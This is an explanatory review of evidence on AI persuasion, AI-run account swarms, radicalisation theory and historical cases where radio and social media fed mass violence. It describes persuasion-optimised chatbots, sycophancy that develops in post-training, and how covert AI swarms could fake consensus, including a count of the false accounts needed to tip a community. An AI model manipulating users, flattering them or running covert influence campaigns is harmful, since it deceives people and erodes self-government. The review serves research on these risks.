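# AI persuasion, radicalisation and online movements: the evidence on whether they could cause catastrophic social harm

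## The concern and the terms needed to judge it

Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) is software, such as ChatGPT, that can hold a dialogue in ordinary language. It can argue for a position, and in experiments it shifts people's opinions. It can also write posts for thousands of false accounts. The concern is that either use could help cause mass violence or the breakdown of a society's ability to govern itself.

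Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe the political side of the concern in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. In their most extreme scenario, AI-run accounts spread small but growing doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices, until the public will tolerate "emergency" measures such as a postponed election. They present this as a conditional claim, separate from the trends they regard as documented. The other side of the concern is violence by people who come to hold extreme beliefs, accept killing for them, and find others who will join in.

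Catastrophic social harm means mass death, large-scale communal or civil violence, or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda meets this definition. A lone attacker who kills ten people does not, and neither does a covert campaign that changes the result of one election, as long as voters can still remove the winner at the next. A society can lose the ability to govern itself without any deaths, so evidence about violence alone is not enough to judge the risk.

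### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

People tend to call any influence they dislike "manipulation". Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have tried to define the terms more precisely. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist. The paper calls persuasion rational when it works through reasons and evidence, and manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in ways that degrade the person's decision-making.

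In their example, a fitness coach persuades rationally by explaining the proven health benefits of exercise, but manipulates by shaming a client about their body. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, for example if the coach says that a normal test result shows early heart disease. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it works by threat, as when a robber with a knife gets someone's wallet without convincing them of anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps these distinctions and also separates out nudging, which rearranges a person's options, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level.

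Rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to distinguish in theory than in real conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that many conversations mix the two, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes the distinction as contentious in practice.

The DeepMind researchers distinguish between harm in the process of persuasion, meaning damage to a person's judgement, and harm in its outcome. Rational persuasion can lead to a bad outcome without damaging anyone's judgement. In their example, someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Similarly, an accurate and honestly argued account of a real atrocity may move a listener towards revenge. The distinction matters for catastrophe because anyone who looks only for manipulation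 will miss the harm a chatbot could cause without lying or exploiting a bias. Persuasion is therefore best defined broadly, as any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, excluding threats. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning.

### Radicalisation, movements and influence operations

Radicalisation has no agreed definition. Scholars at the University of Oslo, who call the concept heavily contested, cite a broad definition of it as a growing willingness to pursue or support radical changes that conflict with, or could threaten, the democratic legal order. British government guidance for staff in schools, health care and local authorities, *Notice, check, share (accessible)* (2026), defines it more narrowly as the process of a person legitimising support for, or use of, terrorist violence. Someone who wants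 to abolish parliament but rejects bloodshed fits only the first definition. In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2008) instead describe a scale along which individuals or whole publics move as their beliefs, feelings and behaviour grow more extreme in support of conflict between groups.

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extreme beliefs, to accept violence for them, or to take part in that violence. The definition has to cover both opinion and conduct because people often have one without the other. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. They estimate that this represents about 50,000 adults in each country. Those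 who acted numbered perhaps in the hundreds, and McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people also join a violent group out of love for a friend, or for revenge or status, without holding any of its ideas when they join.

An online movement is a group of people who share a cause and recruit, encourage and direct one another mainly over the internet. It often has no membership list and no leader whom everyone obeys. Mobilisation means getting people who already agree with a cause to act for it.

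An influence operation is an organised and usually covert campaign to change what a public believes or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) defines such operations by their covert or deceptive methods, regardless of who sends the message or whether it is true. An operation can affect what people do without changing their minds. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online, used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The operation mobilised people who presumably held their views already.

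### The chain from exposure to mass harm

For AI to contribute to a catastrophe in any of these ways, several things must happen in sequence. A message must reach people, and some of them must start to believe it or believe it more strongly. Some of those believers must then feel a personal duty to the cause, and some of those who feel it must act. They must find others and act together, and their actions must grow until they kill people on a large scale or disable a government.

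| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that mostly bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People see the message and pay attention | Platform data; records of influence operations |
| Change of belief | Opinions shift or harden | Randomised experiments with chatbots |
| Commitment | A person takes on the cause as an obligation | Studies of online communities; life histories |
| Action | The person does something for the cause | Case files of attackers; experiments, for small lawful acts |
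| Coordination | People act together | Studies of movements; simulations |
| Harm at scale | Violence or institutional collapse spreads | Past episodes of mass violence |

These links don't always occur in the order shown in the table. A person who joins through a friend, for example, may act first and believe later. A single attacker with a weapon able to kill thousands could act without coordinating with anyone. If the harm is the loss of self-government, the "action" may be as mild as staying at home when an election is cancelled. Still, most routes to catastrophe require most of these links, and a strong effect at one link can fail to produce any effect at the next.

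No kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make this point about the first two links in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They borrow from political science the idea that persuasion requires receiving a message and then accepting it, and they observe that research on AI has mostly tested acceptance. Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to read the message, whereas voters can scroll past it. In the paper's experiments, a chatbot moved opinion about as much as a campaign video did. But in May 2025 the researchers judged that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because it was hard to draw large numbers of voters into such conversations. They expected that to change as more people used chatbots.

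Other evidence has different gaps. After a mass killing, it is clear that every step leading to it occurred, but it is very hard to work out how much the messages contributed. Files on attackers leave out everyone who read the same material and did nothing.

### Where AI can enter

A campaign can use AI as a tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed expert institute based in Israel, and who told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Typical posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Used this way, AI lowers the cost of writing content but does much less to get it seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

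AI can also draw someone in through conversation without anybody intending it. Exposure is no obstacle here, because the user starts the conversation and returns to it. According to the same review, multiple studies have found that products built to hold users' attention, including some AI companions, can foster dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous acts. This route is weaker at a later step in the chain, because a private conversation may change one person profoundly without connecting them to anyone else.

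Finally, AI can be a member of an online group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) records that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts and that users summon chatbots into public political arguments. AI can also take part covertly through an AI swarm, which consists of many AI-run accounts that keep separate identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to responses. Schroeder and colleagues' main worry about swarms is synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. If people look to what others think before they commit themselves, a swarm could affect the later links of the chain, where a single chatbot has little influence.

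### How a language model becomes a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large network of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. In pre-training, developers run a vast amount of text through the network, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network wrongly predicts what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text, including arguments for most positions defended in print, but it does not yet handle conversation well.

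Post-training turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers train the model further on sample dialogues, then have people rate its answers and train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Because people tend to like agreement, this step can unintentionally produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Developers can also train directly for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far a given reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download, change and run) from about 6 to about 9 points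 on a 100-point opinion scale. That made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model, so a developer does not need a big laboratory to reach that level of persuasion.

The easiest way to make a model more persuasive is to change its prompt, the written instructions it receives before or during a conversation. Anyone who can type can do this. One prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues tested told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The prompt that worked best told it to concentrate on facts and evidence.

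### How to read a persuasion experiment

In those studies, British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after the session. Researchers randomly assigned each person either to talk with a chatbot arguing for a set position or to join a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards measures the conversation's effect. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 60, the effect is 10 percentage points.

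Studies also use points to report shares of people. When Chen and colleagues report a rise of about 13 points in support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, they mean that about 13 more people in every hundred backed it. An average shift of 10 points on a scale, by contrast, could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely. Because violence depends on a very small minority, how the shift is spread among people may matter more than its average size.

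Relative figures can also make small differences look large. The fact-heavy prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic one, but the absolute effects were 10.6 and 8.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.84 to 2.75 points. Such an interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well; over many repeated experiments, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true value. If the interval includes zero, the experiment has not settled whether there is an effect. Among commercial models, for instance, the interval for the change in persuasiveness from ten times more computing power ran from a fall of 1.18 points to a rise of 1.85. By contrast, giving the chatbot personal information about the listener added 0.43 points, with a narrow interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so there is probably a real gain, but it is certainly small.

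All of these are attitude effects, meaning changes in stated opinion compared with a control group. A behavioural effect is the corresponding change in what people do. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately. They asked participants to record their opinions on a slider and then, in the political version, to sign a petition and give up part of a cash bonus for a cause. In some settings the AI shifted both opinions and behaviour. Experiments cannot go much further than that. As the same researchers say, inducing real harm in a study would be indefensible, and no ethics board will approve randomly assigning people to join violent groups. Evidence on the links beyond small, lawful acts therefore comes from observing people without assigning them to groups.

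## Theories of how extreme beliefs spread and become collective violence

Claims about the later steps, from commitment to mass harm, rely heavily on theory. Psychologists have mostly tried to explain how one person comes to take part in violence. Sociologists and economists have asked why large numbers of people sometimes act together when almost none of them would have done so a week earlier.

### How one person comes to take part

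In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam compared radicalisation to a staircase that narrows as it rises. People on the ground floor feel unjustly treated. Some climb to the first floor, where they look for remedies. On the second they grow angry at whoever they blame, and on the third they adopt a morality that justifies terrorism. On the fourth they join a terrorist group, and on the fifth they see enemy civilians as less than human and so as legitimate targets. The theory assumes that nobody can skip a floor, so it predicts that people approve of terrorism before they join a terrorist group, and that anything that keeps them off a lower floor also keeps them from the top.

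Some people do not follow this order. McCauley and Moskalenko's review of the staircase and rival models cites Marc Sageman's study of 172 participants in jihad against the West. The study found that family and friendship ties were key to how they became involved. Sageman later described people who took up the ideology only after such ties had brought them into a militant group.

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues replace the staircase with three factors: needs, narratives and networks. The need is for significance, the wish to matter and to have other people's respect. Kruglanski treats motives such as revenge or devotion to a leader as special cases of it. The narrative is an ideology that presents terrorism as justified, and the network is the people who promote it. Networks matter partly because groups build a common picture of the world. *Psychological Factors in Terrorism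 and Counterterrorism* (Kruglanski and Fishman, 2009) calls this a shared reality.

On this account, a person becomes dangerous when a need for significance, a violent narrative and a supportive network come together. Someone who reads violent propaganda but already feels respected, or whose friends all reject it, should be at much lower risk. A chatbot can plainly supply the narrative, but it is much less clear that it can replace the network. McCauley and Moskalenko object that the need for significance is so general that it is hard to distinguish from older theories of frustrated status. Almost everyone wants to matter, so the need alone is a poor guide to who will act. They add that security officials would find it easier to look for a grievance or a friendship with a known militant.

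McCauley and Moskalenko object to the staircase because it shows the move from approving of terrorism to joining terrorists as just another floor. They think opinion and action change through different psychological processes, and they draw a separate pyramid for each.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to take up violence | Breaks the law by attacking civilians |
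| Third | Justifies violence for the cause | Breaks the law for the cause |
| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes legal political action |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one may be low in the other. The estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act is rough. It compares the number of known jihadists with the number of people who gave radical answers in a poll, so a differently worded poll would change it. But thoughts are also more common than acts in other areas. About 45% of college students report suicidal thoughts, for example, while 5% ever attempt suicide. Experiments with chatbots also suggest that attitudes and actions are separate, since AI seems to change them by different means.

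Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals from the same five countries. Both groups distrusted their governments, hated Western foreign policy and had felt some exclusion from society. The radicals were more likely to have protested, studied at university and held jobs. The terrorists had a simpler and shallower conception of Islam, which counts against theories that deeper belief leads to violence. The samples are small, but grievance did not distinguish the two groups.

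People with weak opinions can become violent through a series of small acts, each slightly more serious than the last, or through a group that has cut itself off from everyone else. People with strong opinions may lack an opportunity to act, and McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few radicals do. Humam al-Balawi, for example, spent months promoting jihad on the internet and did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at an American intelligence base in Afghanistan.

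Lone attackers are the hardest cases for the two-pyramid model to explain. Some resemble school attackers: they have few social ties, a grievance, mental health problems and experience with weapons. Others are socially connected people with an unusual sympathy for victims. Clayton Waagner, an American opponent of abortion, resolved to act while holding the body of a stillborn granddaughter, and later shut down clinics across the country with anthrax threats. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that in such cases emotionally charged radical opinion may lead directly to radical action. A chatbot that radicalised someone in private, without any group, would have to produce an attacker of one of these two kinds.

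McCauley and Moskalenko's latest statement of the theory, *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), calls for more attention to people's beliefs about mass opinion, which can encourage or discourage violence. Models of collective behaviour start from much the same idea, that people look at what others are doing before they act.

### Why similar crowds behave differently

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, models how a group will act given its members' preferences. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join a riot before that person does. It depends on what the person expects to gain or lose by joining. For instance, each rioter's chance of arrest falls as more people riot. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while a cautious citizen may wait until 80% or 90% of the group has joined.

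In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. This replacement raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51 and reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

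For any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at step t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. After the instigator acts, r is 1%. The riot then grows in the original crowd, where F(1%) is 2%, but stops in the altered crowd, where F(1%) is 1%.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but the same kind of jump appears when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are. As the spread widened, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A message that widened the spread without changing the average could therefore set off a riot, and an experiment that reported only the average shift would not detect the change.

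The model also implies that a crowd can be violent without its members having violent convictions, so people's behaviour is not a reliable guide to their beliefs. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it was right to break the law and didn't much want to. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing.

Small changes in a crowd's makeup can prevent a full-scale riot in this model. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about 37% of them contain no instigator, and another 14% have exactly one instigator but nobody else who would join a single rioter. So just over half produce at most one rioter. When Granovetter's simulations gave friends more influence than strangers, the 100-person riot most often shrank to one rioter, whereas the stalled riot rarely grew beyond five or ten.

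Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people apply their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people sometimes join too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew crowds of 100 from a population at Granovetter's critical point. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the crowds rioted almost in full, and in the rest the riot failed to spread. With errors, participation reached 100% within about 25 steps, or ten steps in crowds of 1,000, because someone eventually joined early and prompted others whose thresholds had not yet been met. Groups of ten remained unpredictable because they had too few members for such errors to help.

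This gives average opinion back some of its importance. The outcome in a small group may depend on whether one particular person turns up, but when a group is large and has time to wait, Macy and Evtushenko advise organisers to worry less about finding instigators and more about raising the general level of interest. A chatbot that slightly shifted the opinions of millions of people would matter more in their version than in Granovetter's, provided that it also made them more willing to act.

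### Hidden opinions and sudden revolutions

People often cannot see how many others agree with them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, observes that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government that most people privately dislike can therefore look secure. If a minor event then makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few people speak openly. This makes the opposition look larger again, and support for the government may collapse within weeks.

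*Now out of Never* (1991) applies the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989. Citizens had hidden their hostility to communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. Public opposition could grow very quickly once enough of them lost their fear. On this account, East Europeans already thought the system was bad but had to learn that their neighbours agreed.

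The theory explains the surprise well, but it may be hard to test, since observers can rarely measure hidden opinions until people reveal them. It also leaves out how governments respond to protest. East Europeans had taken to the streets before, but in 1989 their rulers did not defend themselves as the Chinese government had only months earlier. A model of what citizens think of one another cannot explain that difference. Kuran writes about revolts against governments, but people can hide hatred of a neighbouring group for the same reason, and a sign that others share it could lead to violence against that group.

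### Reinforcement and committed minorities

News, like a cold, can spread through a single contact. Sociologists call behaviour that needs encouragement from several contacts a complex contagion. It tends to spread better in tight clusters, where people's contacts also know each other, because one person may be encouraged by three or four of them. Links between distant strangers carry news quickly, but the person at the end of such a link hears from only one source.

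Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested whether behaviour spreads better through clustered or random networks, using 1,528 members of an online health community. Each was assigned six or eight anonymous "health buddies", with the links arranged either in overlapping clusters or at random. Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to register too. Over six paired trials, registration reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register than one alone. A third added a smaller gain, and further invitations had no measurable effect, though few people received that many.

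Researchers often cite complex contagion to explain demanding or risky behaviour, and it makes sense that people would want more reassurance before risking arrest than before trying a website. Centola's experiment measured registration for a forum, so it did not test this. Registering takes little effort, and more than a third of members did so even in the random networks.

Centola later studied how a few people can replace a habit that a group already shares. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired players at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. Both players earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices and never learned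 the size of the group. Every group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates, people working for them who always typed a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, between 72% and 100% of ordinary players adopted it. The largest minority that failed to change the group's name was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

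Centola and colleagues do not expect the critical share to be a quarter in every setting. They say it depends on factors such as how many past rounds people take into account. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites theoretical models that put the share anywhere from 10% to 40%, and observational work in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off large changes in language or customs.

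Ashery and colleagues ran the same sort of game with language models instead of people. In each game, the players were copies of one of four models, the newest from mid-2024. Each copy received the rules and a record of its last five rounds, then picked a letter from a list of ten. Players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Groups of 24 settled on a single letter without being told to, and with three of the four models this took no more than about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

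The groups developed preferences that single copies did not have, so testing one copy alone would not have revealed them. In one model, a copy with no history chose almost evenly between the letters Q and M. By the third round, the copies chose M about 56% of the time because they responded differently to equivalent histories of success and failure. The groups later settled on M more often than Q.

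Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters and added copies of the model that always gave the other. The share of committed copies needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% (one copy in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already favoured. In another model, groups abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed copies. The groups had tipping points much like those in human groups, but at no consistent share. Simulations of the public that use language models, and large groups of interacting AI agents, may therefore have tipping points that tests on people would not predict.

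### What a false count could do

In all these models, people respond to what they can see of others, so someone who can fake that could change how they act. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, one convincing fake rioter would be enough to restart the riot. The instigator and the fake would make two visible rioters, so both people with a threshold of 2 would join, and the riot would then spread through the entire crowd without anyone changing their opinion. Kuran's revolutions likewise depend on how large the opposition appears, so a false surge could in principle have the same effect as a real one. This is the theoretical basis for the worry about synthetic consensus.

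The confederates in Centola and colleagues' experiment were a covert, coordinated minority, and they succeeded. Covert accounts can also keep a public quiet. The same paper mentions the 50 Cent Party, people whom the Chinese government has reportedly rewarded for anonymous social media posts that celebrate national pride and distract from shared grievances. In Kuran's terms, such posts would make critics feel more alone than they are and give them more reason to stay silent, which may be as dangerous for self-government as a false uprising.

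To fake a minority that makes up a quarter of a group, an operator needs one false account for every three real members, which means 100 accounts in a forum of 300 people and a million on a platform with three million. If Centola's result applies here, several false accounts around one person should also achieve more than the same number scattered widely. For both reasons, small, close-knit communities are easier targets than whole nations. Running many consistent identities in such communities used to take a lot of human labour, and AI reduces that.

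Fake accounts can exaggerate how many people will join a riot, but they don't give rioters the safety of a real crowd, in which the police cannot arrest everyone. People who come to a square expecting thousands and find a dozen may go home, which gives others a reason to leave. Fake accounts are likely to work better for acts that happen entirely online, or for starting a gathering that real people then join.

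### Unmeasured thresholds and missing opponents

Nobody knows the thresholds of an actual population. Granovetter admits that they are hard to measure before people act and that they depend on the situation, so a person's threshold may differ from one riot to the next. An analyst can infer thresholds afterwards from the order in which people joined, but this method fits almost any outcome, so it explains very little by itself.

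The 1978 paper reports one attempt at prediction, which used data on family planning in Korean villages. No one has comparable data on willingness to kill. David Dozier estimated from 18 villages how women's thresholds varied with their circumstances, then predicted uptake in five others. When those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, but it relied on some information that would not have been available in advance.

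A different problem with the naming games is that their players had no attachment to any name and earned money by agreeing. They also lost money on every mismatch, including those with confederates, whereas social media users can ignore false accounts without penalty. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to established behaviour can add resistance. In their model, a bias towards the old convention would raise the critical share only slightly, but they did not test this on people who cared about the outcome.

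Models of how a minority changes the name a group uses for something leave out the resistance that a minority would meet in a civil war, where the majority may have weapons and can organise against the minority once it notices it. The state can make joining riskier, though a clumsy crackdown can bring in new recruits. Granovetter allows that some people might join a riot at 50% participation and leave at 90%, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals. If a crowd has enough of these people, the number taking part may never stabilise. His model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else, whereas the Watts riot of 1965 in Los Angeles consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. Sustained killing usually needs people who give orders and supply weapons, and none of these models includes them.

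## Historical evidence: when media helped cause mass violence

In past massacres, people gave orders and supplied weapons, and in some a radio station or social network also spread hatred of the victims. Broadcasters aim at audiences who will welcome the message, so places that hear a lot of propaganda may have been more violent anyway. To isolate the medium's effect, researchers compare places where access differed for reasons unrelated to violence, such as a hill blocking a radio signal.

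### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In the early 1990s Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of about 10%, and its government was fighting a Tutsi-led rebel army. In April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane. Hutu extremists took over the government, and by July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that extremists had founded in 1993, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to exterminate them. Its presenters made clear that nobody would punish the killers and that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy.

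*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated RTLM's effect on participation in the violence from differences in radio reception across Rwanda's hills. Yanagizawa-Drott used radio-engineering software to predict which parts of each village could receive the station, then compared villages within the same commune (a local administrative area), adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. The study measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence (mostly by militias) and 433,000 for individual violence.

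The basic model is log(h) = βr + controls, where h is the number of people prosecuted in a village and r is the share of the village with reception. The estimate of β was about 0.5, so going from no reception to full reception multiplied participation by about e^0.5, an increase of 62% to 69% depending on the controls. Few villages came near full reception, though, and a more typical difference of one standard deviation raised participation by 12% to 13%. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio signal.

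Much of the effect on militia violence came from broadcasts reaching neighbouring villages. When the share of people with reception within 10 kilometres rose by one standard deviation, militia violence rose by about 48%. Reception further away made no difference, and individual violence did not spill over between villages. A likely explanation is that the broadcasts influenced some militia members, who then travelled to nearby villages and recruited others. One killer recalled that the enthusiasm of outside reinforcements put the most pressure on local men.

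Yanagizawa-Drott then used the model to estimate that without RTLM, about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part, or 10% of the total. The station accounts for 29% of militia violence in this calculation but only 6.5% of individual violence. The paper also attributes about 50,000 deaths to the station, but this assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the organisers would have found a substitute for the station.

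The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier been more sceptical in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, which draws on a survey of 210 perpetrators in 15 prisons. Asked whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85% of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus also notes that the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards, when most of the killing was over. This evidence is thin, because only four of the 34 surviving transcripts definitely come from the worst month of the killing. Straus concluded that the radio's effects were marginal and conditional, and repeated this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

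The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. If RTLM brought in 10% of the participants, the other 90% would have taken part without it. And a man recruited at a bar by a militia leader had no way of knowing whether the leader had been listening to the radio. In Straus's survey, the minority who said radio had incited them committed more violence and were more likely to have led the killing. They may already have been the most willing to kill, but the pattern is consistent with radio mainly influencing the people who organised others.

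*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) points out a more serious problem with the 10% estimate, which is that the map shows where people could receive the station, not who listened to it. Rwandans heard the radio at markets, in bars and at other people's houses, and many probably carried sets to fields higher up the slopes, where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told a crowd what he had heard. Danning, who then worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages not used to fit the model, and found that it did not. Given two random villages, the model picked the one with more violence 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

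Neither point is decisive. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make an effect look smaller, although errors that follow the terrain could bias it in either direction. A cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence may also barely improve predictions when so much else varies between villages. But Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, used new data on coverage and what they describe as more accurate measures of participation, and found no significant link between coverage and participation. They did find that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, and suggest that the broadcasts helped to form the critical mass that started it. Straus had found no clear match between coverage and early violence, but he relied on guesses about the station's range.

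The 10% estimate is therefore still disputed, and the evidence that RTLM made the killing start earlier is now stronger than the evidence that it increased the number of killers. An earlier start may have caused many deaths, because it left people less time to flee.

### Nazi radio before and after 1933

Until 1929, German radio programmes were mostly cultural and educational. The democratic government then introduced pro-government political news and gave the Nazis no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with stronger and weaker radio signals before and after these changes.

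"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. By March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control, radio was helping them, and accounted for an estimated 2.9 percentage points of their 43.9% vote. Later that month parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliamentary approval, and by the summer every other party was illegal.

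Radio did not put Hitler in office, however. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while radio stations were neutral or hostile, and Hitler became chancellor because conservative politicians miscalculated in their negotiations. The Nazis also fought the March 1933 election by arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. Radio helped them consolidate power after they had taken office and gained control of the stations.

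Elections no longer measured support for the Nazis under the dictatorship, so Adena and colleagues counted antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and early deportations of Jews. Most of these deportations followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger in 1937 raised the number of deportations by about 21%. The effect was largest where hostility to Jews was long-standing, which the researchers judged partly by whether local people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350.

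In places with a sizable Jewish community but no such history, stronger radio reception was associated with fewer deportations and fewer letters. A massacre six centuries earlier is a crude guide to what people thought in 1937, but votes for extreme nationalists in 1924 also predicted where propaganda would work best. If the broadcasts had only signalled that antisemitic acts would go unpunished, they might have had no effect in tolerant towns, but they should not have made people there less willing to denounce Jews. At least some of the effect therefore came from changing minds, in one direction or the other.

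### Facebook, VKontakte and attacks on minorities

Social media differ from radio in that users write most of the content and a technical fault can temporarily cut people off. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2020) found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted crimes against refugees in Germany, particularly in municipalities where more people used social media. Those places may simply have been more hostile to begin with, but then the pattern should continue when people cannot use Facebook. Müller and Schwarz tested this using the timing of major Facebook and internet outages, and concluded that social media can help violent crime spread.

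In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues studied VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, which a student in St Petersburg founded in 2006. Its first users included many of his fellow students, so the network spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to his university in those years. Cities with more users went on to have more ethnic hate crimes, but only where nationalist parties had done well before the network existed. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people find accomplices. A survey experiment also indicated that the network had made some young and less educated people more xenophobic. Danning cites a similar result for the United States, where broadband raised racial hate crime only in areas with more racism.

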